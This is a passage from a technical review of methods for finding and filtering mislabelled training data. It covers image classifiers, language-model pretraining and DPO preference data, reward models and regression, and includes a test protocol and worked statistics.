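Chaudhry and colleagues found that a detector's coverage, the share of wrong labels it finds, can matter more than its precision. They mislabelled 10% of a set of chest X-rays, removed suspected errors and retrained, repeating this fifty times. Their detector, which compares feature vectors, reduced test errors by 33.8%, while Confident Learning reduced them by 6.2%. In a related test with 5% noise, Confident Learning found only 16.5% of the wrong labels at 90.7% precision, while their detector found 80.4% at 79.2% precision. On a set of 546 breast images, however,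 their detector found only 3.7% of the wrong labels.

Gains from cleaning are often smaller. *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026) reports improvements on CIFAR-10 at higher noise rates but only minor changes on MNIST. In *An assessment of data-centric methods for label noise identification in remote sensing* (2026), added noise lowered accuracy by 3.7 points and filtering recovered 2.6 on average. Filtering reduced accuracy in some cases, including some where it had not lowered the noise rate. Removing flagged samples lowers the noise rate only if the proportion of them that are mislabelled is higher than the proportion in the whole dataset.

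Filtering failed in a study of 870,514 Google Play apps. In *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction*, Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd (2026) wanted to predict which apps Google would remove for breaking its rules. The labels record only whether an app had disappeared, so they don't distinguish apps that Google removed from apps that developers withdrew themselves. None of the three detectors they tried uses training losses.

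| Apps removed from training | Number | Test AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.7908 |
| Flagged by all three detectors | 5,288 | 0.7899 |
| Unusual features | 30,430 | 0.7882 |
| Most neighbours have the other label | 162,690 | 0.7852 |
| Another model predicts the other label | 185,451 | 0.7681 |

A smaller training set doesn't explain the decline, because a similar model trained on only 100,000 apps reached 0.7937. The test labels have the same flaw as the training labels, so a model that became better at predicting rule-breaking could still score worse. The detectors may also have removed useful hard samples, and this test can't separate the two explanations. Changing the labels of the apps that all three detectors flagged didn't help either. An earlier version of that experiment showed a small gain, which disappeared once Dobles Montalvan and colleagues kept the validation set fixed.

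### A test protocol

These experiments suggest the following test for a new dataset:

1. Set aside a test set before scoring anything, and have people check its labels. Don't clean it with the filter.
2. In a separate trial run, plant known errors of a realistic kind and measure how many the filter flags. Restore the labels afterwards.
3. Mix random flagged and unflagged samples, and have someone check them without knowing which are which.
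4. Train final models on the full set, the filtered set and a set with equally many random removals, using at least five seeds for each.
5. Compare accuracy overall, by class and by group.

The planted errors should mimic the confusions found in hand checks. In a test with 1,000 species, Li, Fan and colleagues' method found 97% of the labels changed to a random species, but only 49% of those changed to a related one. About 300 planted errors are enough for a useful estimate. If the filter flags 210 of them, coverage is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 65% to 75%.

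The hand check measures precision and shows whether the planted errors were realistic. Suppose the filter flags 1,600 of 20,000 samples, and a hand check of 200 flagged samples finds that 120 are wrong. The flagged set then contains about 960 errors. If 4 of 200 unflagged samples are also wrong, about 368 errors remain among the other 18,400, so the filter's coverage, the share of all errors it flagged, is about 72%. However, the confidence interval for the error rate among unflagged samples runs from about 0.5% to 5%, so coverage could be between about 50% and 90%. Planted errors give a narrower estimate, but only for the kinds of error the engineer planted.

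The random control should remove the same number of samples from each class as the filter did. Otherwise, a change in class balance could be mistaken for a benefit of cleaning. At least one model trained on the full set should stop at its best validation epoch, since early stopping may provide most of the gain without any filtering.

Using the same seeds for each training set makes small differences easier to detect. If the filtered set beats the random control by 0.6, 0.9, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.6 points across five seeds, the average gain is 0.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3 to 0.9. This interval accounts for variation between training runs, but not for the choice of test images. In a group with 40 test images and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error from the choice of images alone is about 6 points, so small groups need extra test data.

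*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) warns that filtering may remove a minority class or group entirely. If accuracy rises overall but falls in one group, the engineer can get that group's flagged samples reviewed, restore the correct ones and retrain. If the filtered set does no better than one with samples removed at random, it is safer to train on all the data and use the ranking only to choose samples for review.

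## Language-model data and regression

Engineers have to record or score losses differently for language models and regression models than for image classifiers. An image classifier usually trains on the same photographs many times and chooses from a fixed set of classes. A language model may read each text only once during pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, and a regression model predicts a number instead of a class.

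### One pass over the data

A language model learns to predict each token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. If it reads each text only once, training produces one loss per text. As in any first epoch, memorization can't lower this loss unless the data contain near-copies of the text. But there are no other losses to average it with, and no updates from which to compute v. The loss also depends on when in training the model reads the text.

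Subtracting the average loss of recent batches removes most of the timing effect. To get a full trajectory, the engineer can save the model at several points and run every text through each saved version. Each pass takes about a third of the compute of the original training run, so five saved versions would add about 1.7 times that run's compute.

A small substitute model is much cheaper. Yang, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *SmallToLarge (S2L)*, used one with 70 million parameters to choose data for fine-tuning, the later training on a smaller, more specialised dataset:

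1. Fine-tune the small model and record the loss of every example at regular intervals.
2. Group the examples into 100 clusters with similar loss trajectories.
3. Draw about the same number of examples from each cluster, or the whole cluster if it is too small.
4. Fine-tune the large model on the selected examples.

On MathInstruct, a set of 262,040 mathematics problems with solutions, a 410-million-parameter model did better when trained on 30,000 selected examples than on the full set. Both runs had the same number of training steps, so the model saw each selected example about 26 times and each example in the full run three times. In another test, S2L kept half the data, and the models made as many passes over it as over the full set. One model averaged 65.4% accuracy over six benchmarks with half the data and 65.2% with all of it, but another averaged 48.2% with half and 50.4% with all.

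S2L isn't designed to find bad examples, and it could even favour them. If wrong solutions formed a small cluster of their own, the third step would keep nearly all of them. S2L is relevant to cleaning mainly because examples with similar loss trajectories in the small model also had similar trajectories in a model with 2.8 billion parameters. But the trajectories could have different shapes in the two models, so a large loss in the small model may not mean a large loss in the big one.

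### Length, topic and error

The loss of a text is the sum of its token losses, so longer texts have larger losses. Dividing by the number of tokens removes most of this effect, but short texts still tend to have higher mean losses because the model has little context for the first few tokens.

Averaging the loss over tokens also dilutes errors in long samples. Suppose a correct 200-token solution has a mean loss of 1.0. If one wrong digit raises the loss of a single token from 1 to 8, the mean rises only to 1.035. In a four-token answer with the same initial mean, the same mistake would raise it to 2.75. A correct solution on an unfamiliar topic might have a mean of 1.5 and look far more suspect than the long solution with the wrong digit.

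S2L clustered examples using only their losses, yet most clusters contained mainly one type of mathematics problem, which shows how much the loss reflects topic. Yang, Mishra and colleagues also tried selecting the 50,000 examples on which a model was least confident, the opposite of a small-loss filter. A 2.7-billion-parameter model averaged 54.3% when trained on these and 54.1% when trained on random examples. If most of the large losses had come from wrong solutions, this selection should have done much worse.

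Some correct text is also unpredictable. Each character of a random hexadecimal code has 16 equally likely values, so its average loss can't fall below ln 16, or about 2.77. Ranking texts only against others of the same type and similar length reduces these problems. To find a single wrong digit, an engineer would have to look at individual token losses.

### Skipping high-loss tokens

A loss spike is a sudden jump in a model's training loss. Bad data is one possible cause, and Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, tested whether skipping the tokens with the highest losses would help. They trained a 162-million-parameter model on web text, with a peak learning rate of 0.15, set high to provoke spikes. During a spike, a few tokens had losses above 100, whereas guessing evenly among all 50,260 tokens in the vocabulary would give a loss of 10.8.

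In one experiment, tokens were left out of training if their loss was extreme compared with losses from the previous 256 steps. Skipping 0.2% of the tokens removed the major spikes, but training converged less well. Skipping whole batches whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from recent values and returning the optimizer to an earlier state only postponed the spikes.

Text with very high loss was often harmless. In the most extreme case, the model had to complete "Commandery" after reading "Command", and its loss was 610. When Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues replaced "Command" with a comma and kept the same target, the loss fell to 12.7, even though the new sequence made less sense. The loss spikes also largely disappeared in five pairs of matched runs when they gave the model's normalization layers adjustable scale factors. The large losses therefore came mainly from the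 state of the model, but a filter based on loss would have flagged the data as bad.

Bad data can also destabilise training. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) added random tokens to clean text and trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters for less than one epoch. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps. None of the 20 runs on clean text at each model size diverged, but 15% of the runs of a 35-layer model diverged when 5% of the tokens were random.

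Noise drawn from only five tokens caused more divergence than noise drawn from all 200,000, and it would be harder to find by its loss. Suppose 55% of the tokens are noise, and the model has learned this share but can't predict where noise will appear. With five noise tokens, it gives each a probability of about 0.11, for a loss of 2.2. With 200,000, the loss is about 12.8. A loss filter would easily catch the 200,000-token noise but could rank the five-token noise below many ordinary words.

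Zhang, Garg and colleagues found that a language model's attention logits can help distinguish divergence caused by noisy data from divergence caused by high learning rates. The model uses these logits to calculate how much each token should draw on the others. At step 1,000, the maximum logit was above about 4,000 in set-ups where high learning rates caused divergence, and above about 1,800 where noisy data caused it. This check doesn't use the loss, and it can help an engineer decide whether to clean the data or change the training settings.

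### Wrong preferences and difficult ones

Preference data consist of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer marked as better. A flipped pair has the worse answer marked as better. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on such pairs by increasing the margin

margin = β [ln(P(chosen) / P₀(chosen)) − ln(P(rejected) / P₀(rejected))]

loss = ln(1 + e^(−margin))

P is the probability that the model gives an answer, P₀ is the probability before preference training, and β sets the scale. The margin starts at zero, so every pair begins with a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. If training raises the margin to 2, the loss falls to 0.13. If the same pair had been flipped, its margin would be −2 and its loss 2.13.

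Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, filter pairs by this loss. They split the data in half, train a model on each half and compute the losses on the other. They do this three times, average each pair's losses, and train the final model on the pairs with the smallest averages. The ranking by average loss had correlations of about 0.93 with the order in which models learned to tell each pair's better answer from its worse one.

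The table gives their results on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset of about 61,000 pairs. The win rate is the percentage of prompts for which an AI judge preferred the model's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's. The second figure in each cell is the win rate corrected for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Training data | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 12.5 / 15.1 | 15.5 / 18.2 |
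| All pairs, with labels flipped if a reward model disagreed | 13.1 / 15.4 | 15.9 / 19.1 |
| The 50% with the smallest losses | 28.9 / 27.1 | 25.3 / 24.9 |

Filtering helped far more than correcting labels, so Gao, Li and colleagues argue that most of the harmful pairs are correct but too difficult for the model. They probably overstate the benefit of filtering in the table, because they took the results for training on all pairs from an earlier paper, but tuned the learning rate for their own method and chose the 50% cut-off using the same test prompts. In their own runs with four models, the win rate was still 9.4 points lower when training included the difficult pairs.

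They also tried flipping the labels of the 40% of pairs with the largest losses in a smaller dataset, which didn't help. Relabelling a whole group helps only if most of its labels are wrong, so this result shows only that wrong labels weren't a clear majority of the high-loss pairs. The smaller dataset is also known for its high quality, whereas UltraFeedback contains known label errors.

A test with different model sizes supports their explanation better. The best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion. If errors alone explained the harm, the best share should depend less on size, because a wrong label is wrong for every model. However, a larger model may also rank errors more accurately, which would let it keep more good pairs before reaching the bad ones.

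Difficult pairs can still be useful with a different training objective. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured difficulty by how close the two answers' quality ratings were, not by loss. On UltraFeedback, they trained with DPO on the clearer pairs and then used the 7,387 closest pairs for ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the chosen answer. This worked better than using DPO on all the pairs. The result doesn't show that the close pairs were labelled correctly, because when two answers are about equally good, either is a reasonable example to imitate.

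### Correcting flipped pairs

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) keeps suspect pairs but adjusts how the model trains on them. It subtracts a running average from each pair's margin and divides by a running standard deviation. A high result suggests that the label is correct, a low one that the pair is flipped, and one near zero that the pair is a tie. The training loss combines three parts: one reinforces the label, one reverses it and one keeps the margin small.

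The method starts with ordinary DPO because the early margins are too small to be informative. This differs from image classification, where the early losses are the most useful, because DPO measures only how far the model has moved from its starting point.

PLC-DPO won 60.5% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, averaged over 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, while the next-best method won 55.5%. Its benefit over filtering is less clear. ROPO, which combines filtering with a noise-tolerant loss, beat ordinary DPO 56.5% of the time when Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged a 7-billion-parameter model's answers to one set of prompts. PLC-DPO beat ordinary DPO 56.75% of the time in the same test.

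Subtracting the average margin also creates a risk for difficult pairs. Suppose the average is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.5. A correct pair that the model has only begun to learn might have a margin of 0.2. This margin is positive, so the model already ranks the pair as labelled, but the standardised margin is −1.6. If the three parts start with equal weights and both of the method's temperature settings are 1, about 92% of the weight goes to reversing the label. A starting weight that favours the given label would reduce this risk.

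Flipped labels are easiest to find when one answer is clearly better. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested this in simulations that flipped labels only for pairs whose strength of preference exceeded a chosen minimum. As that minimum rose from 1.5 to 4.5, the share of flipped pairs detected rose from 70% to 98%, and precision rose from 83% to 94%. The method used clean validation data for tuning, which an engineer with a real preference dataset may lack.

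Small-loss methods also work on reward models, which learn to score individual answers. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flipped some training preferences and compared the models' scores with the original ratings. On the HelpSteer dataset, scores from the model trained with Co-teaching explained 12% of the variation in the ratings, and scores from the model trained with a variant of DivideMix explained 26%. The DivideMix variant also did better on the other two datasets.

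None of these experiments compares removing mislabelled pairs with removing correct but difficult ones. An engineer could do this by deliberately flipping some labels in a preference dataset and training three models: one without the flipped pairs, one without an equal number of correct pairs with the largest losses, and, as a control, one without the same number of random pairs. If removing the correct high-loss pairs helps as much as removing the flipped ones, difficulty is a large part of the problem.

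### Errors with a size and a sign

A regression label can be wrong by a little or a lot, and the sign of the error shows whether the label is too high or too low. The size of the error alone doesn't identify a bad label, because some targets are harder to predict than others. If a model's price predictions are usually within $50,000 for small flats but only within $400,000 for mansions, a $200,000 error is suspicious for a flat but ordinary for a mansion.

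Seedat, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *TRIAGE*, account for this by comparing each training error with errors on a separate calibration set:

1. Save the regression model at several points during training.
2. For each calibration sample, subtract the prediction from the label and divide by the typical error on similar samples.
3. Scale the error on each training sample in the same way. Its score is, in effect, the share of calibration errors below it.
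4. Compute the mean of the sample's scores over the saved models, called its confidence, and their standard deviation, called its variability.
5. Remove samples whose confidence is close to 0 or 1 and whose variability is low.

A score near 1 means the label is far above the prediction, and a score near 0 means it is far below. The flat in the example has a scaled error of 4 and would score close to 1, while the mansion has a scaled error of 0.5 and would score nearer the middle. Scores can't exceed 1, so a single very large error doesn't dominate the average as it can with squared errors.

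TRIAGE removes samples with steady errors and keeps those with fluctuating scores. This is the reverse of flagging time series as abnormal when v is high. However, as with averaged probabilities, a mean close to 0 or 1 limits how much the scores can vary.

Across ten datasets, the trajectory-based rankings from different model designs had an average correlation of 0.91. Ranking by the final error was about as consistent, so using trajectories didn't make the ranking more stable. It did change the ranking somewhat. When Seedat, Qian and colleagues divided the samples into three equal groups by each score, about 77% fell into the same group under both.

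Their most detailed filtering test involved predicting blood levels of PSA, a marker for prostate cancer. They had data on many American patients but wanted a model for British ones. The table shows the mean squared error on British patients for different numbers of British calibration samples.

| Training data | 10 samples | 100 samples | 500 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All American patients | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
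| American patients kept by TRIAGE | 0.051 | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| British calibration samples only | 0.092 | 0.052 | 0.041 |
| Both countries, no filter | 0.060 | 0.049 | 0.042 |

TRIAGE helped most when there were few British samples. With 500, training on those samples alone worked better. The American patients typically had higher cancer stages and PSA levels, and TRIAGE removed patients of this kind. Their records could be correct, so the improvement didn't necessarily come from removing errors. Removing these patients could also make a model for American patients worse.

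### Reducing the weight of large errors during training

Interatomic potentials are regression models that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. They learn from quantum-mechanical calculations, some of which stop before reaching an accurate answer. *Injecting Domain Knowledge from Empirical Interatomic Potentials to Neural Networks* (2022) dealt with bad energy values by using a loss that ignores errors above a fixed limit, and performance fell without it. Lam, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Cutting Through the Noise*, use a limit that changes as the model improves:

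1. Keep running estimates of the mean and standard deviation of the losses.
2. For each sample, compute z, the number of standard deviations by which its loss exceeds the mean.
3. Compute a weight w that falls smoothly from 1 to 0 and equals 0.5 at a chosen threshold, such as z = 3.
4. Multiply the sample's loss by w² before updating the model.

With a threshold of 3, a sample at z = 1 keeps about 96% of its influence, one at z = 3 keeps 25%, and one at z = 5 keeps 0.05%. For squared errors, reducing a sample's influence is equivalent to moving its label towards the model's prediction. A regression label can be moved partway, whereas correcting a class label usually means choosing another class.

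The threshold depends on how common bad samples are, because they raise the mean and standard deviation. If a share p of the dataset is bad, the average z of the bad samples can't exceed √((1 − p)/p), which is 3 at 10% and 2 at 20%. At 20%, a threshold of 3 would leave typical bad samples with at least 70% of their influence. Lam, O'Neill and colleagues designed the method for datasets with up to about 10% outliers and say that the threshold can reflect the share of outliers.

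One test of the weighting method used 1,000 arrangements of the atoms in aspirin, with 10% of the accurate forces replaced by values from an older, less accurate set of calculations. After 2,000 epochs, the median force error was 27.0 meV/Å with the weights and 94.0 meV/Å without them. Good and bad samples were hard to distinguish in the earliest epochs, but the weights of the bad ones were close to zero by the tenth epoch. A trial run on a small dataset may need more epochs because each epoch has fewer steps. With 850 training samples and batches of eight, for example, an epoch would have only about 106 steps.

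They also compared continuous weighting with a trial run followed by retraining. When they trained the first model for all 2,000 epochs, they needed at least two rounds of reweighting and retraining to reach a similar error. Stopping the first model at epoch 240 helped slightly, but the result was still worse than with continuous weighting, and the procedure took almost twice as much computation. They didn't try a much shorter trial or average the losses over epochs, so the comparison doesn't rule out a good early-loss filter.

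The weights also improved a simulation's estimate of water's diffusion coefficient, which measures how quickly molecules spread out. A model trained on accurate calculations gave 2.31 × 10⁻⁹ m²/s. Models trained on poorly converged data gave 1.79 without the weights and 2.11 with them, so the weights removed about 60% of the difference.

On SPICE, a dataset of more than two million molecular arrangements, the sample weights reduced the energy error by a factor of 2.5 in the first epoch and 3 by the fortieth, but hardly changed the force error. The samples with low weights included overlapping atoms and other physically unrealistic arrangements. The validation data came from a manually cleaned subset, so the test doesn't show whether the model became worse on unusual but valid arrangements.

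The result from the first epoch suggests that running weights can work when a model sees each sample only once. In Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues' language model, a similar comparison with recent losses removed the spikes but made learning worse. The results may differ because many of the outliers in SPICE were unrealistic samples, while the large token losses came from an unstable model. An engineer can check whether the samples or the model are the cause by computing the flagged samples' losses with an earlier saved model or one trained from a different seed. If the losses are large only in the original model, the samples are probably not the cause.
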